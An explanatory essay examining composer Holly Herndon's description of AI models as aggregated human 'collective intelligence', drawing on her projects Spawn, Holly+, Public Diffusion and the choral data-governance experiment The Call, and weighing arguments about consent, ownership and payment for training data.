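# Holly Herndon's view of AI models as aggregated human culture

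## What does Herndon mean by calling AI collective intelligence?

Holly Herndon (born 1980) is an American composer and artist who has worked with machine learning since the mid-2010s. She grew up in East Tennessee singing in church choirs, later became deeply involved in Berlin's techno scene, and in 2019 defended a doctorate at Stanford University's Center for Computer Research in Music and Acoustics. She does most of her AI work with her partner, the British artist Mat Dryhurst, and the two often give interviews together.

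In debates about AI, Herndon is best known for proposing to call it "collective intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A generative model is a program that learns patterns from many examples and produces new text, images or sound that follow them. Herndon prefers her term because she regards such a model as combined human work and knowledge. She put it most briefly in Scientific American's *This musician built an AI clone of her voice*: "AI is just collective intelligence—aggregated human intelligence." Most of that statement is defensible, but the word "just" is hard to defend.

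### How training turns many examples into one model

Training starts with a collection of examples, the training data, which software converts into numbers. The model is a very long list of adjustable numbers. It predicts part of an example, such as the next word of a sentence or the next instant of a recording. A program measures the error and adjusts the model's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the numbers capture patterns across the whole collection, such as which words tend to follow which, or how a sung vowel fades.

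An engineer can delete the examples after training and the model will still work. Each contributor has only a slight influence on numbers that every other contributor influenced too. Models mostly store patterns rather than copies, but they memorise some examples, especially ones that occur many times in the data, and can reproduce them almost unchanged.

Herndon's own word for making new media this way is "spawning". In a conversation published in *Holly Herndon* (Obrist and Denny, 2023), she distinguished it from sampling, the older practice of reusing a piece of a recording. Sampling reproduces a particular sound one to one, while spawning produces new work "in the logic of something that came before".

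She took the word from Spawn, the voice model that she, Dryhurst and the software developer Jules LaPlace built for her album *PROTO*, released on 10 May 2019. VICE's *Holly Herndon’s New, AI-Spawned Album Is Full of Humanity* reports that they first trained it on Herndon's and Dryhurst's voices, then invited about 300 members of the public to record more. Those people sang and recited texts, and they also snapped their fingers and tapped beer bottles with their keys, because Spawn responded well to sounds that start sharply and fade fast.

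For the song "Swim", Herndon trained Spawn on recordings of an ensemble singing a variety of phrases, as she explained on The Ezra Klein Show's *'Artificial Intelligence?' No, Collective Intelligence* (2024). The software of the time could handle only one note at a time, so she split the choral writing into single melodic lines and fed them to Spawn one by one, using either a piano or a voice synthesizer (she no longer remembered which). Spawn returned each line in the ensemble's timbre, the tone colour that distinguishes one voice or instrument from another. The output was so scratchy that it took a skilled mixing engineer to blend it with clean studio recordings of the human singers.

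So the melody came from the composer and the timbre from the ensemble. The division is even clearer on another track, "Godmother". Herndon trained Spawn on her own voice and then fed it tracks by the producer Jlin, whose music is mostly percussion. Spawn produced a strange kind of beatboxing, because it had only Herndon's voice to turn the drums into.

From this, Herndon learned how tightly a model's output depends on its training data. She told Klein she was not sure she would have grasped how much that matters without training models herself. She told Obrist that the material she and her collaborators gave Spawn was "the only world that AI knew". In the VICE interview, she applied the point well beyond music, using it to explain racist Twitter bots and to warn that a courtroom program trained on past convictions would perpetuate their injustices.

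She also uses it to explain why commercial music generators, which train on everything, sound so average, or "mid" in her word. This fits a little awkwardly with her enthusiasm for aggregation, because she gets strange and distinctive results by shrinking the collective to a few hundred people, or to one, and choosing what they sing. Spawn's contributors knew they were training a model and could hear themselves in the result. In 2019 she contrasted them with the "invisible ocean of people and data" that companies scrape from the internet. *PROTO* is strong evidence that a model's output reflects its training data, but much weaker evidence that people whose work disappears into a scraped dataset belong to a collective in any sense they would recognise.

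### From grievance to celebration

Herndon expressed an early version of this idea before Spawn. In *An interview with Holly Herndon*, from around the time of her album *Platform* (2015), she described technology as neutral, or as "an extension of human thought" that contains everything good and bad in human interaction.

Herndon used the phrase "collective intelligence" in a November 2018 tweet, which Jacobin's *Holly Herndon’s Revolutionary AI Music* quotes in full. She called AI a deceptive and overused term. She wrote that it was "often just us (our labor/data), in aggregate", harnessed by a few people to produce value. She suspected that those few could act with more impunity while "fairytales about sentient robots" distracted everyone else.

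Herndon also expressed hope about technology early on. The headline of Peirson-Hagger (2019), *Technology should free us up to be more human together*, comes from her, and the same hope appears throughout the *PROTO* interviews alongside complaints about "platform capitalist mega-companies". By May 2024 she was emphasizing the hope more. When Klein asked about the 2018 remark, Herndon answered that models aggregate the intelligence of all of us and that leaving people out of the account does them a disservice. She compared AI to group singing, which she regards as a technology for coordinating people, and called it a great human accomplishment that deserves celebration. She still had economic concerns. Klein suggested that questions of pay look different if AI is the output of a whole society rather than a few software geniuses, and she replied that this more or less summed up her work of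 the past several years.

In November 2025, about a week after the opening of *Starmirror*, her Berlin exhibition with Dryhurst, Herndon used a new slogan, "Artificial means human-made", in an interview with Quincy Mackay titled *Artificial Means Human-made*. She placed AI in a line with musical notation, the printing press, the church organ and the synthesizer, and said she found it comforting that AI "still comes from us". Dryhurst went further in the same interview, saying that "none of us are special, but in aggregate we are incredibly special."

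The Scientific American interview is undated but comes from the same months. Herndon mentions a show then running in Berlin, and Artdaily's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst transform K21 gallery* (2026) says that show ran from 31 October 2025 to 18 January 2026. In the interview, she replaces the tweet's "often just us" with "just" and no longer mentions the few who capture the value. The occasion surely explains part of this, since an artist presenting an exhibition has less reason to lead with a grievance than somebody posting on Twitter. She also kept building tools for consent and payment throughout these years, so her emphasis seems to have changed more than her views.

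### Four claims in one phrase

Herndon tends to combine claims that need separate support. The most solid is the causal claim that a model can do what it does because of the human work in its training data. Spawn demonstrates this about as directly as possible.

Herndon then claims that AI is not alien. In Adobe Design's *Rethinking creativity in the digital era*, she rejected the description of AI as an "alien collaborator" and said she saw it as a way to "aggregate and organize human collaborators". This is a fair account of where AI comes from, but we can't infer much from it about how AI behaves, because people make plenty of things they do not understand. Herndon knows this. In the interview with Mackay, she cited a banker's explanation that his colleagues failed to stop the subprime mortgage crisis because they did not understand it. She also told Scientific American that AI might force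 people to see themselves as "maybe not the only creative actors in the universe", and moments later called it just aggregated human intelligence. These two views are hard to reconcile, because a model that is only aggregated human intelligence would not be a second creative actor.

Herndon's view that AI is an achievement worth celebrating is a value judgement, which no fact about training can establish. In 2018 she started from the same idea, that AI models aggregate human culture, and used it as grounds for a complaint. The two views are compatible, because a remarkable joint accomplishment can also be a bad deal for most of the people who contributed to it.

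Herndon also claims that creativity has always been collective. This is a claim about history, and whether it is true doesn't depend on AI models. Her examples come mostly from how art gets made. Films have always needed many people, artists' studios put one name on the work of a whole staff, and a pop star is often "an avatar for a whole machinery of people". For *Starmirror*, she and Dryhurst brought in the lighting designer Bianca Peruzzi and let her make her own creative decisions, which Herndon says made the show far better.

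### The voice and the lone genius

Herndon uses the voice to explain what the individual does if everything is collective. People learn to speak by mimicking those around them, picking up language, dialect and inflection, but each person then uses her voice for her own purposes. Herndon told Obrist that her own voice is a product of East Tennessee, California and Berlin, but that she performs it as an individual. In an interview with Bauman (2025), *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst on Artificial Psychedelia*, she called the voice a "communal organ that you perform with agency" and recommended this as a way to think about AI models.

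On this analogy, training corresponds to the years of mimicry, and using the model corresponds to speaking. Holly+, which Herndon worked on with the Barcelona company Voctro Labs around 2021, is a fitting example. It is a model of her voice that other people can sing through in real time. When Dryhurst sang into it during testing, she heard her own voice with a British accent, and found this so uncanny that she left the room. The model had combined her timbre with his accent and performance to make a sound that no earlier recording contained.

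The analogy fits large commercial models less well. A child picks up an accent from people who are in the room talking to her, whereas companies that scrape the web gather material from strangers who mostly don't know it is happening. The companies also own their models and rent them to millions of users, which nobody does with a child's voice, and this difference leads to arguments about ownership and payment.

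Herndon concludes that AI "explodes this lone genius myth", which she ties to the twentieth century, when, as she describes it, an individual genius gave an object value by touching it. In this view, authorship remains, but it moves to an earlier stage and is credited to more people. She and Dryhurst call their work "protocol art" because they set the rules and conditions under which songs or images are made, and they count making training data as part of the work. Herndon writes music for a model to learn from, and in an interview with Art Basel she spoke of presenting training data "as art-making itself". She compares their role to that of directors who work with specialists.

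This idea is easy to accept if it means that the usual credits are too narrow, but it would be false if it meant that individual talent hardly matters. Dryhurst rejects that stronger claim. Talking to Mackay about Rod Temperton, the little-known Englishman who wrote many of Michael Jackson's songs, he said the record would not have been as good without Jackson. The word "collective" also tends to obscure whether people chose to take part. Peruzzi agreed to join a project, knew what it was for and was credited by name. None of this is true of someone whose photographs end up in a scraped dataset, so calling them both collaborators makes aggregation sound more cooperative than it is.

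### Is it "just" collective intelligence?

Taken literally, the sentence in Scientific American would mean that human contributions to the training data account for everything a model can do. Herndon's own recordings are evidence against this. Spawn was crude, but a few years later Holly+ could sing Dolly Parton's "Jolene" cleanly and in tune. The data had changed, since Holly+ used recordings of her natural singing voice, but the methods had changed enormously too. In the early experiments, she and her collaborators turned sound into pictures, altered the pictures and turned them back into sound, which she told Obrist "sounds terrible". Better algorithms fixed much of this. The amount of computing power used in training also matters, even when the examples stay the same. And Herndon suspects that Suno, a commercial music generator, is boring partly because hidden instructions limit it to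 three-minute songs with verses and choruses. If she is right, a company's design decision shapes the output along with the data.

Herndon could reply that engineers and chip designers are people, so their work belongs in the aggregate. That is true, but by that standard a jet engine is also collective intelligence, and the phrase no longer refers specifically to the singers, writers and photographers whose work went into the training data.

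Reinforcement learning is harder to describe as collective intelligence. A model attempts a task repeatedly, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. When a computer can check the answer, a model can learn from attempts that no person ever made. Scientific American describes an AI system that used this method on the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and resolved long-standing potential counterexamples to it. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model went further and disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* The training data cannot have contained the proof, because nobody had found it before.

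The collective still contributed a lot to the proof. Mathematicians had spent generations writing down the definitions and techniques that a model needs to attempt such a proof, and a human who found it would have relied on them too. Herndon has a better way to describe this than "just". Speaking to Adobe Design about choirs as a metaphor for AI, she described an effort that "couldn't exist without its contributors but becomes entirely new when gathered". Her description says that the result depends on its contributors, without denying the role of the algorithms and computing power or that the theorem is new.

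In this weaker form, she is right about today's language, image and music models, which would be useless without the human work they train on. But how much of an ability comes from the contributors varies greatly. The ensemble supplied nearly all of Spawn's timbre, while the contributors' share is much harder to state when a model produces a proof that none of them knew. Any argument from a model's origins to what its contributors are owed has to account for this variation.

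## Why would a shared origin justify collective claims on a model?

In an October 2024 interview with Art Basel, Herndon called AI models "collective accomplishments that require experiments in collective ownership and compensation." She was explaining The Call, an exhibition for which fifteen UK choirs recorded training data and helped govern its use, but her statement covers models in general. She did not explain why a joint accomplishment would require joint ownership. Thousands of people help build an airliner without owning any of it, though they at least agreed to the work and were paid.

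### Why contributors would need to act together

A large model needs examples from a huge number of people, and hardly any single contribution accounts for much of its value. As Dryhurst told Mackay, models "rely on all of us as a group, but no one in particular". A developer can therefore ignore one photographer who asks for money, because the model would be about as good without her pictures, but could not ignore most of the world's photographers asking together. So anyone who wants a share of the proceeds has to claim it as part of a group.

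Suppose a company sets aside $1,000,000 for the people behind 40 million training images and divides it equally, so that each image earns 2.5 cents. A photographer with 200 images in the dataset would get $5, and finding and paying her would probably cost more than that. If the photographers kept the million together, they could hire lawyers or negotiate better terms.

Each image can be worth more in a smaller pool. Jordan Meyer founded the company Spawning with Herndon, Dryhurst and Patrick Hoepner. In Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, he cites research suggesting that about 600 images are enough to teach a model nearly all it can learn about a concept, even one it has never encountered. If the same imaginary million dollars were divided among 600 images, each would earn about 1,667 dollars. No real buyer may ever pay that, but bargaining power clearly depends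 on more than the number of people. A few dozen artists who own most of the good images in some style have more to bargain with than ten million strangers whose holiday photos are interchangeable.

This arithmetic doesn't settle the question of consent, because someone may not want her work in a model at any price, and 2.5 cents doesn't measure how much she minds. Klein had the opposite reaction when he learned that Meta had trained AI on pirated books that he thinks included his own. He said on The Ezra Klein Show that part of him wanted to be paid, but he did not want to be left out. If anything, the tiny shares strengthen the case for letting individuals refuse, since a developer loses almost nothing by removing one person's pictures.

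### From "many contributed" to "many are entitled"

So far the argument explains how contributors would have to organise if they wanted money, but not why anyone owes it to them. To show that, Herndon needs another premise, something like "people who help to make a valuable thing acquire a share in it", which few people accept without exceptions. For example, English speakers built their language together over centuries, but novelists don't pay them for it.

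Shared origin is also compatible with quite different conclusions. If everyone helped to make AI models, perhaps everyone should be free to use them. Perhaps the public should own them through the state, which would benefit even people who never posted a photograph. Or perhaps developers should pay only the contributors they can identify and leave the rest of human culture as free as it has always been. Choosing among these requires a principle that shared origin does not provide.

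Herndon told Adobe Design that her rule for "data manners" is "Treat someone as you would like to be trained on." Her colleague Meyer said that he does not want to make commercial media with a model that competes with people who were in its training data against their will. His principle seems the stronger of the two, because it explains why an illustrator has a complaint against a model that English speakers don't have against a novelist, who does not put them out of work. But both principles are about consent and harm. They do not depend on AI being collective, and would apply just as well to a model with a single contributor.

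Herndon's sentence is easier to defend if the emphasis falls on "experiments". She would then be asking people to try out arrangements and see which ones work, which doesn't require proving that every contributor is a part-owner.

### Klein's objection

AI companies can use Herndon's premise too, as Klein pointed out to her. They argue that creation has always been collective. Scientists build on earlier science, and Herndon herself absorbed folk music, choral music and German techno. By this argument, a company that trains on everybody's work is doing nothing new and should be free to carry on and keep the profits. Klein observed that societies give people a lot of individual ownership over their works despite this shared inheritance, and asked what might be different about the scale and nature of AI models.

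Herndon answered that there is "a middle ground that can work for everyone", between people who want everything open and people who want "strict IP lockdown" (IP is intellectual property). She based this on the difference between sampling and spawning. In her view, training does not copy a recording as sampling does, because the machine reads or listens and learns, so the law is less clear. But a trained model, unlike a sample, lets a stranger perform as the person it was trained on. In The FADER's *Holly Herndon on the power of machine learning* (2021), she had worried that someone could give a dead singer "entirely new phrases" that the singer never approved.

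The first part of this reply, that training makes no ordinary copy, helps the companies, which say roughly the same in their own defence. The point about performing as someone else is much better. A company with a voice model can let a million strangers use Dolly Parton's voice, which a singer who grew up on her records cannot do. Existing law covers this only partly. Dryhurst told Art Basel that nobody can copyright a voice, although other rights would get him into trouble if he sold a CD under Taylor Swift's name.

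Her answer works best, though, for one recognisable person. Someone with three photographs of a bridge among 40 million images can't complain that the model performs as her. So spawning gives Herndon good grounds for individual claims over a voice or a style, but much weaker grounds for a collective claim by everyone in the dataset. She also didn't take up Klein's question about scale, though it might have helped her, since no human student absorbs millions of works and then sells the results to the whole world at once.

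### Holly+

Herndon's first experiment along these lines was Holly+, a model of her own voice. She, Chris Deaner and Yotam Mann of the company Never Before Heard Sounds built the version released in July 2021. Anyone could upload audio and get it back in her voice. She told The FADER that people could publish the results without paying royalties. She also said that being this open was easier because the model still sounded scratchy, and that a more natural likeness would raise new questions.

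The profit share applied only to works that artists submitted for official approval by the Holly+ DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members vote on how to run a shared project and spend its money, usually with the help of blockchain software. According to the Holly+ auction page, half the profit from an approved work went to the artist, 40% to the DAO's treasury to pay for new tools, and 10% to Herndon for the use of her likeness. Resales carried a 10% royalty, split in the same proportions.

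Dryhurst later told Art Basel that the scheme shared profits from "any media created with her voice 50-50 back to Holly". Under the published terms, creators of unofficial works owed nothing, and Herndon personally received a tenth of the profits from official ones. His "50-50" makes sense only if "Holly" includes the treasury. Herndon told Klein that the sales made a "small profit", enough to continue building tools.

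Holly+ is less collective than it looks. The training data came from one person. The DAO started with Herndon, Dryhurst, their management team and the two developers, and artists could join once it had accepted their work. Herndon justified this shared stewardship with her view that the voice is communal. But the people in East Tennessee from whom she learned to speak got no vote and no money, and presumably nobody thinks they should have. Holly+ rewards people who contribute to the project now, which is sensible but differs from rewarding everyone who helped to form the voice.

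### The right to refuse

Spawning's early tools let people refuse to have their work used for AI training. Have I Been Trained is a website where people can check whether their images appear in training datasets, and the linked Do Not Train registry lists works whose owners want them left out. Website owners can also post a file called ai.txt to state whether developers may train on their site's contents. According to Artwrld's *A Live Talk With Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst*, Spawning worked with the image platforms Shutterstock and ArtStation in 2023 to opt 80 million artworks out of Stable Diffusion V3, an image generator.

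An opt-out is an individual right, because each owner decides about her own work and other contributors cannot overrule her by vote. Herndon therefore defends both individual and collective claims, and she puts the individual ones first. She told Klein that developers should ideally have asked permission from the start. Since they did not, she wants opt-outs to become standard, after which "you can start to build an economy around an opt in". This order makes economic sense, because few companies will pay for data they can take for free. However, silence counts as permission under an opt-out, even for people who have never heard of the registry.

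In that May 2024 conversation, Herndon said the opt-out standard was gaining traction and cited the European Union's AI Act as a precedent. Two years later, evidence of adoption was weak. Data Licenses' *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, an entry in an independent catalogue, described the Have I Been Trained site in April 2026 as under maintenance and noted that the registry works only if developers choose to honour it. Spawning also makes software that helps developers check for opt-outs before training. Data Licenses' *Spawning Data Diligence* lists it as live, with its latest release in October 2024.

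The numbers for ai.txt are worse. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, tracks the file on its page */ai.txt*, and in July 2026 it found the file at 4 of 502 publishers. That is almost no adoption, though news publishers are only one group of possible users. Herndon seems to accept the general problem. She told Adobe Design that the solutions so far "require either government enforcement or widespread adoption."

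### A public base and paid fine-tunes

Her most developed proposal splits a model into two layers. Developers would train a base model on public-domain works, and individuals or groups would fine-tune it on their own work and earn from the result. Spawning's image generator Public Diffusion is meant to be such a base. Meyer explained in the Spawning interview that nobody holds rights in its training images, so an artist's own pictures would be the only copyrighted work in her fine-tuned version, and she would own it. She could set a price for it as a "style plug-in" and keep most of the subscription money. A group of anime artists could pool their pictures and do the same.

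This plan avoids the 2.5-cent problem. Nobody has to work out what one picture among millions is worth, because the base images are free and the income goes only to a small group of identifiable contributors. But the far larger collective behind the base model, many of whose members are long dead, isn't paid, though its descendants get a free model.

*Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes the training data, a set of 12.4 million images called PD12M. All of them are in the public domain or carry a CC0 notice, by which an owner gives up all rights. Spawning's *The Making of PD12M* says the team selected them from about 38 million. Software wrote the captions, and unless that software also learned only from public-domain material, the model draws on other people's work without their permission.

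People who use the dataset get some say in it. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who tested Public Diffusion without pay in early 2025, reports in Cybernetic Forests' *Are Other AIs Possible?* that anyone can inspect the training images and report problematic ones. Public Diffusion also shows a similar picture from the dataset next to each image it generates, which he calls an indirect form of citation. Spawning left out Creative Commons pictures that require attribution because an image generator could never properly credit their creators.

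Relying on the public domain leaves gaps in the model's training data. Meyer's team found only about ten corgis in the dataset, far too few for the model to learn what a corgi looks like. Herndon and Dryhurst's Starmirror app is meant to fill such gaps by sending people to photograph what is missing. These contributors opt in and give their pictures away.

Dryhurst told Mackay that Public Diffusion "will be owned by nobody and everybody". This differs from collective ownership in one important respect, because nobody could set terms for using a model in the public domain, as members of a housing cooperative can decide who lives there and what they pay. A large company could build a product on the model without paying or asking anyone. Herndon may well think this is an acceptable trade-off for a model that every artist can use safely. It is still the "free use for everyone" answer, and any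 collective ownership or compensation would have to come from the fine-tunes.

By mid-2026, a version of Public Diffusion good enough for testing and exhibitions existed, but there was no sign of a general release. During the private beta, Meyer had said that Spawning aimed to release the model the following year, with weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that anyone could download. Villa Albertine's *Holly Herndon and Mathew Dryhurst*, a residency page from February 2026, says the artists were "currently training" it. On 16 June, Spawning's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, listed no public models. Later that month, Artdaily described Public Diffusion as a proof of concept in the artists' Düsseldorf exhibition.

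The status of PD40M, a planned set of 40 million public-domain images, is more confusing. Dryhurst told Mackay in November 2025 that he and his collaborators had released it, but Villa Albertine described them as still working on it three months later. Spawning's Hugging Face page listed five datasets in June 2026, none named PD40M. Dryhurst may have meant the nearly 40 million images that Spawning had already gathered on its Source.Plus platform, according to the company's *Announcing Source.Plus*. PD12M, at least, is free to download, and Meyer and colleagues consider it large enough to train a base model, so anyone with enough computing power could build one without waiting for Spawning.

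## What happened when fifteen choirs were asked to govern their training data?

The Call had several hundred contributors whom Herndon and Dryhurst could meet, record and ask. Holly+ had only one contributor, and nobody can consult the people behind Public Diffusion's millions of images, many of whom are dead. Serpentine, a public art institution in London, showed The Call at Serpentine North from 4 October 2024 to 2 February 2025 and used it to test whether singers could govern data they had made together. The singers who responded had fairly clear preferences, and Serpentine wrote many of those preferences into a licence. What happened to the recordings after that is much less clear.

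### Songs written for a model

Serpentine's exhibition page, *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst*, quotes the artists' reasoning that if all media is training data, "let's turn the production of training data into art instead." So they began by composing music for a model to learn from. Their songbook of hymns and vocal exercises covers every phoneme, or distinct speech sound, in English, according to PC Gamer's *Artists teach a choir of GPU fans to sing with AI*. This coverage matters because a model can hardly learn to sing a sound that its training data lacks, just as Public Diffusion could not learn corgis from ten pictures.

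Herndon told Bauman that the music mixed the British choral repertoire with Sacred Harp, an American tradition of unaccompanied communal hymn singing. Software helped write some of it. For the hymn "O'er the Wires", the artists used a composing model from Algomus, a research group at the University of Lille.

Fifteen community choirs then recorded the songbook, from Carnoustie on Scotland's east coast to Penarth in south Wales. Herndon travelled between them by car with her mother and her one-year-old. At each session, eight soloists wearing headset microphones stood in a circle with the rest of the choir around them. Four more microphones picked up the whole group, and an ambisonic microphone in the middle captured sound from every direction. Serpentine's *Data Card* gives the total as 483 recordings, or about 240 gigabytes.

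*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team chose the ambisonic microphone to "future-proof" the dataset. This didn't entirely work, because two of the microphone's four channels contain the same signal in every session but the first, as Serpentine's *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* notes.

Researchers at IRCAM, a French institute for music research, trained the choral models with the artists and with help from engineers at Stability AI. BCS's *The Call at the Serpentine* describes how visitors could join in with their own voices in the gallery, which the architecture studio sub had fitted out like a chapel. The exhibition also included The Hearth, an organ powered by the kind of fans that cool AI chips.

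### The choir as a picture of the model

In The Call, the choir stands for the AI model. Each singer contributes a little, and the voices blend into a sound that no member could make alone. Herndon told Bauman that choirs are "a really easy way for people to wrap their heads around" collectivity.

The comparison works less well for control. Choristers listen to one another and adjust as they sing, and any of them can stop. The singers in Carnoustie and Penarth never sang together. Software combined their voices into a model that can keep producing singing long after they have stopped. Someone has to arrange separately for the singers to have any say over what it produces, or for whom.

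Choirs are also an unusually easy case. Before anyone records them, they are already groups with names, regular rehearsals and some way of making decisions, and their members know each other. If choirs could not govern their data together, there would be little hope for photographers whose only connection is that a company scraped their websites. But success with choirs would be weak evidence that those photographers could do it too.

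### Asking the singers

The original plan was a data trust, in which a steward manages data for the group that contributed it. Minutes from January 2024 in the *Quarterly Community Calls* of Future Art Ecosystems, Serpentine's art and technology project, describe a choral database that would be "held in a trust". By the time of the exhibition, the team was instead testing a trusted data intermediary, a body that negotiates and enforces terms between the singers and AI developers. It consisted of Serpentine curators, legal experts and an independent data steward, Jennifer Ding, who was the choirs' main contact.

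Ding began with Zoom conversations that any chorister could attend. She explained how recordings become a model and asked the singers at which stages they wanted more information or control. The team then sent out a survey about how developers should use and credit the recordings. The team learned early that singers disliked the word "data" for what they did. They called it "dehumanising" and "disembodied", though they also found the idea exciting.

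4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, while over 25% were uncomfortable with people outside the project training one. Over 92% wanted credit for their choir, but only 34% wanted individual credit.

Ding and colleagues take the gap between 4% and 25% as a sign that openness about data practices reduces distrust. They may be right, but the singers had also met the artists and sung their music, and that familiarity would explain the gap just as well. People who strongly objected to the project had also presumably stayed at home. Ding and colleagues have better evidence for their argument that a blanket opt-in or opt-out misses what people want. At least a fifth of respondents did not object to the artists training a model but did object to others doing so, a distinction that a single yes-or-no question would have hidden.

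The number of respondents is unclear. Ding and colleagues report "over 100 responses from each of the 15 choirs", which would be more than 1,500, but they also say the project involved hundreds of choristers. They probably mean a little over 100 responses in total, with every choir represented. If so, the 4% who were uncomfortable with the artists were about four people.

The team used a separate vote to work out licence terms. They ran it on Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements to agree with, disagree with or pass on, and then groups voters who answer alike. The team supplied 20 statements about possible users and uses. Only 37 people took part, an average of two or three per choir, but they cast over 700 votes because each person could vote on all 20 statements.

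Polis sorted the voters into three groups. One was relaxed about sharing and reuse, and the other two were wary of public sharing and of anyone making a profit. Still, about 90% of voters agreed that the dataset should go to users who comply with the licence terms. Around 80% were interested in sharing for non-commercial purposes if users credited the choirs and released their own results on the same terms. Ding and colleagues therefore recommended CC BY-NC-SA, a standard Creative Commons licence that sets those three conditions.

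Thirty-seven volunteers are a small sample for judging what hundreds of singers want, and the 80% amounts to about 30 people. The authors also ran the experiment they were reporting on. Still, some of the results would be hard to dismiss. For example, the preference for choir credit over individual credit would hold among all the singers unless the sample was badly skewed.

### Turning preferences into contracts

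A vote on Polis doesn't bind an AI developer, so the team needed enforceable legal rights. The singers couldn't rely on copyright in the songs, because Herndon and Dryhurst wrote them. But UK law gives each singer rights over recordings of their performance and over their personal data. The lawyers had to combine hundreds of these individual claims to give the choirs a collective one.

They first made a Serpentine company the trusted data intermediary, so that a legal entity could sign contracts, license the dataset and enforce the terms. A performance rights agreement between the company and the choristers then pooled the choristers' rights over their performances. It covers who may use the recordings and for what, security, credit and compensation, but Ding and colleagues give no rates of pay.

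Because a voice recorded on its own microphone can identify a person, the lawyers also drew up a data rights mandate for the soloists. It lets a soloist authorise the intermediary to exercise her data protection rights on her behalf. With eight soloists at each of fifteen choirs, about 120 people could have used it.

Serpentine's *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (February 2025) puts the word "trust" in quotation marks. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for other people and must put those people's interests first. Data does not fit this model well, since nobody owns it the way they own a house. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, which introduces the white paper, identifies participatory decision-making and legal constraints as the main difficulties. The low turnout in the Polis vote illustrates the difficulty with participation,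 and the need to build a group right out of individual rights illustrates the legal one.

Serpentine also had a possible conflict of interest. It represented the singers who supplied the data, but it had commissioned the exhibition and so had an interest in the artists getting that data. The outside law firms AWO and Keystone Law gave legal advice on the choir members' behalf, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

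The licence that Serpentine (2025) issued in January is stricter than the Creative Commons licence Ding and colleagues had recommended, which would have let anyone copy and share the recordings. Serpentine requires each user to agree terms with it and forbids republishing the dataset. Users may train models for non-commercial art, research, education or private use, but may not extract the soloists' recordings. They must release any model they publish under CC BY-NC-SA. Commercial users must ask Serpentine for permission, which it can refuse. These terms probably match the vote better than the recommended licence, because two of the three groups were wary of public sharing.

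The licence still leaves some gaps. If Serpentine revokes it, users must delete the recordings but not the models they have already trained. It also doesn't restrict anything the law allows without permission, so if Parliament let developers train on recordings without asking, Serpentine could not use this licence to stop them. The choirs' credit depends on a code of conduct, but the licence text has only the placeholder "[URL]" where the link to it should be.

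*Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) makes the broader criticism that the choirs consented to training but do not decide who may adapt the model, on what terms it circulates, or what becomes of it after the exhibition. This is mostly fair, although the Polis vote asked about the model as well as the dataset, so the choirs had some influence over both. Under the licence, Serpentine can approve or refuse a new use without consulting the choirs. Herndon wrote on X that the dataset "is owned by the choirs", but it would be more accurate to say that the choirs have a representative and a contract.

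### How did the recordings reach the public domain?

Herndon later described the outcome differently. In an undated interview with Adobe Design, given after Starmirror opened, she said that she and her collaborators had piloted a data trust in which "everyone voted". They learned that people do not want to think about small details or the different uses of their data, "but they like being asked." She said "We ended up putting most recordings into the public domain" and called this the cleanest option they could find.

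If she meant the UK recordings, this was a drastic change. Anyone may use a public-domain recording in a commercial product without naming the choir, and nobody can revoke that permission. Most Polis voters had favoured sharing on non-commercial terms, and nearly all survey respondents wanted credit for their choir. No available source explains how the terms changed or whether the singers agreed.

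She may have been thinking mainly of the newer Starmirror recordings, which were always meant for a public dataset. She introduces the two projects together in the interview and doesn't make clear which recordings she means. Serpentine's dataset card requires users to accept the restrictive licence, and it lists only a compressed preview as available and both complete versions as unavailable. Unless Serpentine has since published new terms, the January 2025 licence is better evidence of the UK recordings' status than one sentence in an interview.

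Her remark about details fits the low turnout in the vote, but it doesn't make a strong case for the public domain. A singer may not want to judge twenty statements about licensing and still object to hearing her voice in an advertisement. The survey suggests that many people cared who used the recordings, whether or not they wanted to manage that use themselves. They have good reason to appoint an intermediary to handle the details and turn down the uses they dislike.

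The practical case for giving the recordings away is stronger, because it ends the work of managing them. Otherwise, somebody has to read each request, negotiate with commercial users and watch for breaches, possibly for decades, and an art gallery may not want that job. Dryhurst also gave a more idealistic reason for openness. In Emergent Magazine's *The Call*, he described contributing work to the public as "a way of becoming infinite", because it does not limit where the work might end up. That idea is attractive for an artist who chooses it, but a chorister in Salford might reasonably prefer some limits.

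### Starmirror

According to Serpentine's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst*, audience members at the closing event of The Call could join the choir and add their voices to the training data. They had no part in the survey or the vote, which had already taken place. Herndon and Dryhurst built their next exhibition around this kind of open participation.

Starmirror opened at the KW Institute for Contemporary Art in Berlin in October 2025 and moved to K21 in Düsseldorf in 2026. Herndon called it "chapter two", the German edition of The Call. The new songbook came from a model Algomus had trained on *Ordo Virtutum*, a twelfth-century musical morality play by the abbess Hildegard von Bingen. Hildegard wrote single melodic lines, and the artists had the model add harmonizing voices.

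The artists turned the main hall of KW Institute for Contemporary Art into a recording studio instead of touring. On seven Sundays, a vocal ensemble and a guest choir led visitors in an hour of call-and-response singing. The guests included a Korean choir, a Chinese academics' choir and the Haneen women's choir. KW's *Starmirror* (2025), the exhibition booklet, says the recordings would form a "public choral dataset" for training a Berlin AI choir, due to debut in Düsseldorf that summer.

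The hall played output from a model trained on recordings of The Call's fifteen choirs and the artists' own sound archive. The choristers had some warning, because the survey had told them that the AI voice would also produce new choral music, but the booklet mentions no further consultation.

For Starmirror, as for The Call, the artists composed music specially for training, worked with existing choirs, and told people what their voices were for. Consent was still opt-in, and silence counted as refusal. Dryhurst told Bauman that "don't open your mouth" was the simple remedy for anyone uneasy about the recording.

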